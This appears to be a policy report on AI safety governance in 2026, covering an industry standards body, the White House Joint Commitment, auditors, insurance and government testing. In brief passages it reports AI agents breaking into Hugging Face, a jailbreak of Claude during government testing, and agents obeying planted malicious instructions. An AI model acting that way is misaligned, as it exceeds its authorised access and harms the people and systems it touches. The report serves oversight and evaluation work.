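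### A standards authority without the government

The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body but never issued it. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to the fullest account, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, blames too little support inside the administration. Both accounts rely on the same original report, and both explanations may be right. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

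On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

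The Authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety incidents. It would also decide how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made and which auditors are qualified to check them. The working group had discussed possible leaders who had served under presidents of both parties, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, Joe Biden's science adviser. It had not yet approached everyone on the list.

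In September, the working group had also not decided whether the Authority would test models itself, how it would share that work with CAISI (the government's testing centre), or what the membership rules would be. The founders did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models in the first round of assessments, though the standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough.

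The plan also did not specify the Authority's enforcement powers. It modeled the Authority on FINRA, an industry body, but included no equivalent of the law that requires brokerages to join FINRA. The companies could create some penalties by contract. Each founder might deposit $3 billion with a bank and lose it if an independent panel found that it had skipped a test. If the panel had a 50% chance of detecting a skipped test, the expected loss would be $1.5 billion, enough to keep both developers in the example testing. But signing would be voluntary, and the developers most likely to skip a test would have the least reason to sign.

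According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public fears by founding a new institution. The Authority would at least differ from the Forum if it could publish a failed test or withdraw a certificate that customers cared about.

### The Joint Commitment

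The companies that had resisted a new regulator were willing to sign a promise. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta (Zuckerberg), OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Huang) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because Trump prefers that name (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft, a founder of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

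Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
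3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that the measures might eventually be worth turning into law. For now, the agreement creates no new legal duties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing the agreement and that Trump praised the industry's "self-policing".

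The accord does more to monitor companies than to penalize them, but even its monitoring is incomplete, because rival developers have no right to see the auditor's findings. The findings go to the audited company's own board, which can dismiss a careless executive but also benefits from an early release. Rivals therefore can't tell whether to keep complying themselves, since in the repeated game a breach known only to the company's board has the same effect on them as an undetected one.

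*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Lawsuits are already putting some pressure on developers. Duball notes that OpenAI faces a class action because its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

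The administration has since asked for more. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers in October to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it met the six signatories, with Musk's SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and they agreed on the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

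| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

Dates make a broken promise easier to notice, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. But the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work, and the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that the companies "will aim" to hold the board meetings. A company could meet every deadline even if its auditor had barely started and its internal standards were weak.

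Developers have kept making promises elsewhere. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among those that agreed to ten principles for responsible development, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland.

By early December, then, developers and officials had produced five main plans. Only the June order and the Joint Commitment were in effect.

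| Plan | What developers would do | Who pays | Who enforces it | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Offer the government early access, if they choose | Government pays for its own tests | Nobody | How much access developers will give |
| Amodei's agency | Pass a federal review before release | Government, if it follows the aviation model | The agency | Whether Congress would create it |
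| Hassabis's standards body | Share models voluntarily at first, then pass tests to enter the US market | Mostly industry | The body, under federal oversight | When tests become compulsory |
| Standards Authority | Follow shared rules on testing, incidents and audits | Presumably its members | Not decided | Membership, and who runs the tests |
| Joint Commitment | Monitor models and hire auditors | Each company | Its own board | What the audits must cover, and by when |

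### Would the rules keep out competitors?

Critics of these plans also worry that the largest developers would write rules to suit themselves. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to complete a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why a company might welcome an expensive rule, a strategy they called "raising rivals' costs."

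Suppose a new safety review costs $30 million per model. That is 0.15 per cent of sales for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, but 20 per cent for a challenger with $150 million. If the challenger leaves the market and the large developer makes an extra $100 million from the challenger's former customers, the large developer gains $70 million after paying for the review, so it would support the review even if the tests were useless.

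A developer can want both safety and fewer competitors, and the tests it proposes may still be useful. Amodei's proposal would also let an agency block Anthropic's own models, so protection from start-ups is probably not its only purpose. How a body charges for its work is easier to judge than its founders' motives. If the two developers in the example shared the $60 million cost of their reviews in proportion to revenue, the challenger would pay about $450,000 and could stay in business.

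Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier, including most work by start-ups and universities, and would give open-source developers a place on the board. This is reasonable for now, but much depends on how the body updates its threshold. If the threshold stays fixed, cheaper models will cross it as the technology spreads, and small developers will have to pay for reviews. If it rises with the best models, small developers will remain exempt even when their models have abilities that caused widespread concern a year earlier.

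Open-weight models make this choice harder. A company that finds a dangerous fault in a model it runs on its own computers can switch the model off, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for open-weight models. Their developers may earn little from each release, since anyone can run the model without paying them. Exempting them would leave a large gap in testing, while charging them a flat fee might stop some from publishing at all. Public money for their tests would avoid both problems.

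Antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, is another obstacle. Rivals can normally write standards together, but American courts have punished them for abusing the process. In the 1980s makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote the code and vote against a proposal to allow plastic, which lost 394 to 390. A plastics maker sued one of the steel companies, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the company was not immune from antitrust law.

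A safety motive may not protect an agreement among competitors from antitrust law either. A society of professional engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. An agreement among AI developers to run the same test would probably be legally safer than an agreement to slow down together, because rivals that jointly hold back new products closely resemble a cartel.

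Government supervision would reduce the legal risk. Courts have allowed stock exchanges to do some things under the SEC's supervision that would otherwise violate antitrust law, and Congress could give an AI body explicit protection. Because the September plan leaves out the government, the Standards Authority would have neither protection and would also lack a way to punish companies that don't comply.

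### What happened in other industries

The chemical industry has tried self-regulation without penalties. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the industry's main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Members assessed their own progress. The association could expel companies that ignored the codes, but expelled none in the programme's first decade.

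Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions", published in 2000. They used government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each substance by its toxicity. To compare large plants with small ones, they measured each plant's emissions against the amount expected for a plant of its size in the same industry.

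Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme made members improve faster, and members improved more slowly than companies outside it. One explanation is that a heavy polluter could use the programme's good reputation without paying to reduce its pollution.

The comparison could understate Responsible Care's benefits if the programme spread better methods to non-members, and it covers only emissions, which are one part of safety. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later reached a similar result with data from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

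American nuclear operators did better. In 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator joined. About every two years, INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes engineers from other companies. It grades the plants and reports the results to the operators' chief executives, who see how their plants compare with everyone else's. The operators' jointly owned insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

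In the 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that INPO's influence depended partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can close a plant. He described the case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO had criticised for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's leaders a damning letter, and the two top executives left in 1988.

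Emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, but nobody can say exactly how much INPO contributed. All the operators joined, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the federal regulator tightened its own rules at the same time. The evidence that INPO succeeded is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care disappointed.

The chemical and nuclear power industries had each suffered a frightening accident and written detailed codes. Chemical companies assessed their own compliance, and a poor result had almost no consequences for them. Nuclear operators had to admit outside inspectors, whose grades were shared with rival operators and an insurer, and a government agency could shut down a plant that ignored the inspectors.

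Electricity companies set up a council in 1968 to write standards for keeping the American power grid running, and relied mainly on voluntary compliance. In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had violated several of the council's standards. Congress made such standards compulsory in 2005. The industry's organisation still drafts them, but a federal energy commission must approve them, and violators can face fines of more than $1 million a day.

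The nuclear approach would be harder for AI developers to copy because they compete with each other. In the 1980s most American nuclear operators were local monopolies, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers and usually pass the cost of inspections on to those customers. Google would be much less willing to let OpenAI's engineers examine an unreleased model. An AI body would need its own inspectors, strict rules against carrying secrets between developers, and enough money to hire people the developers also want.

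## Can private auditors and insurers fill the gap?

Outside firms could do the checking that AI developers won't let their rivals do. Accountants already inspect companies' books on behalf of investors, and insurers inspect boilers before agreeing to cover them. Some scholars want the government to license private firms to oversee AI developers. Others want insurers to set the conditions developers must meet, because insurers would pay for accidents.

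### Licensed private overseers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the licensing idea in "Regulatory Markets", a 2023 paper. The government would set a required result, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators that showed their methods could achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. Regulators would compete for customers by finding cheaper ways to reach the same result, and would lose their licences if they fell short of it.

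Fathom, an AI governance organisation, promotes a related design called independent verification organisations. *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, describes a system in which the government chooses outcomes on matters such as biological risk and child safety, and several organisations compete for licences to verify each outcome. These organisations design and run the tests themselves, so the developer can't choose easy ones.

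| | Regulatory markets | Independent verification organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | Government | Government |
| Who licenses the overseers | Government | Government |
| Who must take part | Every developer the law covers | Under a bill in Ohio, only developers that want its legal benefit |
| Who pays | Developers, through fees | Not specified, but presumably developers |
| Who is liable for harm | The developer, under ordinary law | The developer, but with some protection in court |

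The protection in the last row is meant to attract developers. A victim who sues for negligence already has to show that the developer was careless. Under the Ohio bill, a court would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would need evidence to overcome that presumption. If a developer expects to lose $100 million a year in lawsuits and the presumption would cut that by a third, verification is worth about $33 million a year to it. A developer that expects to lose only $1 million a year would pay no more than about $330,000, which would hardly cover the cost of a serious examination of a frontier model. And if a verifier does poor work, the presumption makes no one safer but still makes it harder for victims to win compensation.

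Competition between verifiers could also lower standards, even if every verifier is honest. If a model has a serious fault that any one verifier would find 80 per cent of the time, a developer that must accept the first verdict has a 20 per cent chance of getting the model through. If the developer can go to five verifiers in turn and publish only a pass, its chance rises to 67 per cent, assuming the verifiers make their mistakes independently.

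Some auditors may be dishonest, or may persuade themselves that a paying customer's product is fine. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and US regulators had officially recognised those agencies. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 eventually lost that rating.

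A government that licenses overseers therefore has to tell good ones from bad ones. With self-driving cars it could count crashes, but rare disasters provide very little data. Suppose it allows one catastrophe per 1,000 years of a developer's operation, and the true risk is ten times as high, at 1 per cent a year. If five developers each operated for ten years, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance of no catastrophe (0.99 to the power of 50), so their overseers would probably look excellent. The government would have to judge the overseers' methods instead, which takes much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

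### Paying auditors from a central pool

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to submit yearly pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in 2013 as "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms".

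The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for the new system and left the others in the old one. For the chosen plants, they made several changes together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, enough to cover a proper audit.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
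- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as one would expect if they were inventing plausible numbers. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit. Auditors who worked in both systems at once reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from finding more honest people.

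The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from one another). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator could close them. Gujarat adopted random assignment as policy in 2015.

The researchers changed everything at once, so nobody can say how much each part contributed. The repeat checks would be the hardest part to copy for AI. A second engineer who measures smoke from the same chimney can get a similar number, but two experts who examine the same model for deception may disagree even if both are honest. Paying auditors from a pool would be much easier to copy, and developers could fund the pool through a compulsory levy.

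### What an auditor can see and publish

An auditor that takes no money from a company may still depend on it for information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, employee-like access. The update also said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate.

METR used its access to investigate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

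METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main benchmark analysis gave an estimate of 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up, but was much less sure of that figure.

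Outsiders learned something from this that Anthropic had not published. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

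However, readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, a fact METR had kept the right to disclose. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Midway through the project, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check would have helped show whether developers do too little safety research.

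METR disclosed that a member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR needs that access to do its work, so its position resembles that of Gujarat's auditors, who risked losing a fee if they upset a plant.

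Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR reported that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The November assessment, by contrast, concerned how Anthropic builds its models, which is commercially valuable information to its rivals.

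A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full November report. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026). Byrne, the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

Anthropic has a reasonable case against publishing the details. A public guide to speeding up AI progress could cost the company money and, if rapid progress is dangerous, do wider harm. These risks are a much weaker reason for refusing a confidential copy to public officials, although each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that the US Congress should subpoena the full evidence.

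Secrecy also makes standards harder to write. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" suggests the science is more developed than it is. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with accepted rules, but an AI auditor often has to decide what to measure and how to interpret it. Other researchers can't improve those methods if they never see the evidence.

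### What Illinois and California require

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. The governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, a developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028.

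The audit checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. *Show Your Work*, a paper from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights that supports the law, calls this "relatively modest" because the auditor doesn't have to assess what a model can do or whether its safeguards are adequate. The audit can therefore be only as demanding as the framework the developer writes. A developer that stops testing after three weeks should fail if its framework promises three months, but could pass if the framework promises only "appropriate" testing.

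The developer also hires the auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat's old system, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to please the client. Requiring the auditor to be independent may prevent the worst conflicts, but it doesn't remove this incentive, which Gujarat's auditors had even though they were outside firms.

Penalties are small for companies of this size. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue, and up to $3 million for later ones. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so victims cannot sue under it. A failed audit might still hurt a developer more than the fine if customers, insurers or courts learned of it.

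California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to developers. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but doesn't require an outside audit. Developers decide which tests to run and what result would stop a release. They must say how they use outside evaluators, but don't have to use any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence for later rules. It argues that companies have much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify what they say.

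Legally requiring developers to follow their own frameworks is still stronger than relying on voluntary promises, but it gives a cautious developer a reason to promise as little as possible. A company that commits to strict testing could be fined for missing its own target, while a competitor with a vague framework would face no fine.

### How insurance can enforce a standard

Insurers have helped create safety standards before. In the 1890s, fire insurers were worried about losses from fires caused by electric wiring and faulty lamps, so they paid an electrical inspector named William Merrill to test equipment in Chicago. The laboratory he founded in 1894, Underwriters Laboratories, went on to write many American product safety standards.

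An AI insurer could influence developers by charging lower premiums to those that pass a particular test, or by inspecting their security before renewing a policy. It could also refuse to cover losses caused by any agent that a developer connects to live equipment without human approval. A deductible, the part of each loss that the developer pays itself, would still give the developer a financial reason to avoid accidents.

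Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because people tend to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Economists call this problem moral hazard. Trout judges insurance by whether the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. If they do, insurance has a "net regulatory effect", meaning it leads to less harm than liability law would alone.

Consider a developer with $200 million in assets and a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing $1 billion of harm. Tests costing $3 million a year would halve that chance. Without insurance, the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $2 million a year. The tests would save it only $1 million a year, so it won't pay for them. If it had to buy $1 billion of cover, the premium would be at least $10 million a year without the tests and $5 million with them. It would then run the tests, because they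 would save more than they cost.

The same developer would not buy that policy voluntarily, because it would pay $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $2 million. Companies that can't afford to pay for the harm they might cause have the least reason to insure against it.

If courts make the largest AI developers pay for the harm they cause, those developers already have the full $5 million incentive to test, because they could easily pay $1 billion. Insurance would add much less for them unless the possible loss was far larger or their managers underestimated the risk. Trout thinks managers are likely to underestimate risk in a young industry with many start-ups and optimistic founders. A high premium would at least force them to consider a danger they might prefer to ignore.

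Trout expects insurance to help less with small losses and with accidents that hurt a product's own users, because customers and courts already discipline developers for those. Trout expects it to help more with catastrophes that harm outsiders.

### What insurers need before they can help

To set a price, an insurer needs to know roughly how often losses happen. Car insurers have millions of past crashes to study, while an AI insurer has no record of catastrophic accidents and only a short record of minor ones. Past losses may also be a poor guide to future ones, because next year's model will have different abilities. The insurer can ask experts to estimate the risk, but it may then add so much to the price to cover its uncertainty that developers won't buy.

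Insurers also need to know who will have to pay. If a bank gives a developer's agent careless instructions and the agent breaks into a supplier's computer, a court might hold the bank, the developer or both liable. Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers can't price AI risk until governments set clear liability rules. Trout finds that insurance would work best if the law made developers liable without proof of carelessness, or made one party responsible for all claims.

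Losses must also be small enough for insurers to pay, and they mustn't all happen at once. If 10,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing $100,000, and their losses are independent, an insurer covering them all will pay about $10 million a year and rarely more than $13 million. If the losses all come from one fault in an AI model the businesses share, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. A small insurer could go bankrupt, leaving the victims unpaid.

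Some insurers have started to avoid AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A customer can learn from an exclusion that the risk is worrying, but the exclusion doesn't make the customer safer. The insurer has no money at stake in an accident it doesn't cover, so it has little reason to inspect.

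Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Even after pooling their money, American insurers could offer only $60 million of cover per plant, far less than a serious accident might cost. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy this cover and added $500 million of government protection. It also capped liability at the total, so the industry got its insurance partly at the expense of potential victims. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a fund that all operators must pay into after a major accident.

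### Trout's case for compulsory insurance

Trout wants a law that requires a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes. Trout thinks a broader law that also covered routine losses would be worse, especially if it allowed low coverage limits and let developers choose almost any insurer. Developers could then satisfy it with ordinary policies that pay for small claims and exclude disasters. Insurers might also compete for customers by charging too little and asking few questions, as some have done in other industries.

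Trout therefore prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. The law would ban "pure captives", insurers owned by one company to cover only that company. A developer using a captive would be moving money between its own accounts and inspecting itself.

Trout also lists safety research among the ways insurers reduce losses, so compulsory insurance could finance the shared research that developers have less reason to fund because others share the benefits. The $100 million project described earlier, which no developer would fund, had a one-in-ten chance of preventing $2 billion of harm to outsiders. An insurer responsible for all of that harm would expect to save $200 million in claims, so it would gain by paying for the research. It would also want every developer to use the result, because it would pay for an accident at any of them.

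Five competing insurers with equal shares of the market would each expect to save only $40 million, so none would fund the project alone. A single insurer wouldn't fund it either if its policies covered only a quarter of the harm, since it would save only $50 million. The argument therefore depends on one insurer with very high coverage limits. Finding anyone to offer those limits may be the hardest part of the plan.

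If a single insurer misjudged a danger, every developer would follow the same bad advice. A mutual insurer would belong to the developers it was supposed to discipline, and they might agree to keep premiums low and inspections easy if they expected the government to pay for a disaster. Nuclear operators' experience with a jointly owned insurer is encouraging, but those operators also faced a federal regulator that could close their plants.

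Experience with cyber insurance is less encouraging. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers often steered investigations after a cyberattack and discouraged written reports, because plaintiffs might use them in court. This made it harder for companies and insurers to learn which security measures worked. AI developers would have the same reason to keep quiet after an accident, so an insurer would need a contractual right to the evidence.

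### Where a public act has to come first

Private firms can begin some of this work without new laws. METR examined Anthropic by agreement, and a bank buying an AI system can require an audit or an insurance policy before it signs. These arrangements work best when a developer wants to prove something to its customers.

Paying auditors fairly is harder to do voluntarily. Developers could set up a shared fund to pay them, but any developer assigned a strict auditor could leave. A law could require every large developer to pay into the fund and let a public office assign the auditors. The planned industry authority may certify auditors, but certification wouldn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient certified auditor. Illinois still has time to pass such a law before its first audits in 2028.

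A law could also give auditors a right to see internal evidence and require them to report it confidentially to a public agency. Bank examiners already work in a similar way, since they see information that would help a bank's competitors and can act on it without publishing it. Under such a law, Anthropic could have kept its methods from rivals while officials checked how METR reached its conclusions.

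Insurance for catastrophes depends even more on the state. Courts could settle who is liable when an AI agent causes harm, but that would take years of lawsuits, and insurers might not offer coverage in the meantime. A legislature could set the rule sooner. It would also have to decide who pays for losses above the insurer's limit, and to make insurance compulsory because the developers least able to pay for a disaster would otherwise go uninsured.

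Neither auditors nor insurers can decide how much risk the public should accept. An insurer would cover a dangerous product if the premium were high enough, and an auditor needs someone else to decide what counts as passing, so Hadfield and Freedman leave that choice to elected governments. The government would also need people who can repeat an auditor's tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat, or it could not tell whether the private overseers were doing their job.

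## What do public bodies contribute, and is the money well spent?

Governments can help produce good AI standards without writing them. They can pay for research, test models, bring rivals together, or buy only from developers that take certain precautions. All of this costs public money, so it is worth doing only if private organisations wouldn't have done the work anyway and a public body can do it well.

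### Tools that stop short of rules

| Tool | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|
| Research grants | Companies neglect research whose value goes mostly to others |
| Shared computing | Universities can't afford experiments on large models |
| Measurement science | Everyone would use a shared test, but nobody wants to pay for it |
| Government testing teams | Buyers and the public can't check developers' claims |
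| Convening | Rivals want a common method but can't agree on one |
| Procurement | Few customers pay extra for safety that protects other people |
| Classified threat information | Private testers don't know which dangers to test for |

Grants and shared computing help researchers outside the companies. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, announced $10.9 million in grants for making AI systems safe, in partnership with the charity Open Philanthropy. For 2026 Congress added $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students access to computing power and data, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for such funding. In September the NSF launched a centre to widen that access (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research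 infrastructure*). But $30 million is perhaps a tenth of what it costs to develop one leading model, and the resource supports AI research of every kind. It can help academics study open-weight models, but it is too small for them to train rivals to the leading models.

NIST's replacement of an old encryption standard in the late 1990s shows how a public body can use convening to find a good method without inventing it, provided the process is fair. The agency invited cryptographers worldwide to submit designs, and 15 designs entered the competition. The entrants and other experts then spent two years publicly trying to break them. NIST chose a design by two Belgians and published it in 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard, which now protects much of the world's internet traffic.

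Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) claims that only a government agency has the authority to bring all the parties together. The Model Context Protocol is a counterexample, since its maintainers got fierce competitors to cooperate without one. A government is more useful when standards work needs people whom companies have no reason to invite, such as the operators of a health portal that an AI agent might attack.

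Government procurement gives a developer a commercial reason to protect outsiders. If federal contracts would earn it $200 million and the required safeguards cost $20 million, it will pay for the safeguards. One of RAND's models for raising security is a scheme of this kind, in which the government authorises AI developers for federal use. The incentive doesn't affect a developer that doesn't want federal customers, such as a foreign company that gives its models away.

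Classified information is the only tool on the list that no private body can supply. A company that wants to know whether its model reveals nuclear secrets can't write a good test, because it isn't allowed to know them. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, on a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the filter had sorted 96 per cent of its test conversations correctly.

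### What CAISI does

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced in June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. The centre has since been renamed CAISSI, following a change of vocabulary across the federal government. Some experts consider the new vocabulary more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial systems.

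Developers agree to let the centre test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024, and MeriTalk, a technology news outlet, reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 that provide for tests before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

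The early tests produced some useful public results. Brookings describes the centre's November 2024 evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which testers got past the model's safeguards with methods that anyone could find online. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. That finding would help a company choose a model for its payroll system. But CAISI's job includes promoting American AI, so the finding would be more convincing if a tester without that job reproduced it.

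CAISI published another DeepSeek evaluation in May 2026, but it may not keep making its test results public. In June, after the press reported that CAISI had been told to stop publishing them, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let it continue where possible.

Much of CAISI's current standards work concerns agents. In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative covering agents' security, identity and ability to work with one another (Almeida, 2026, *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*). Identity is a good subject for a public body because websites and developers may each be waiting for the other to start, and an outsider could end the wait by bringing them together.

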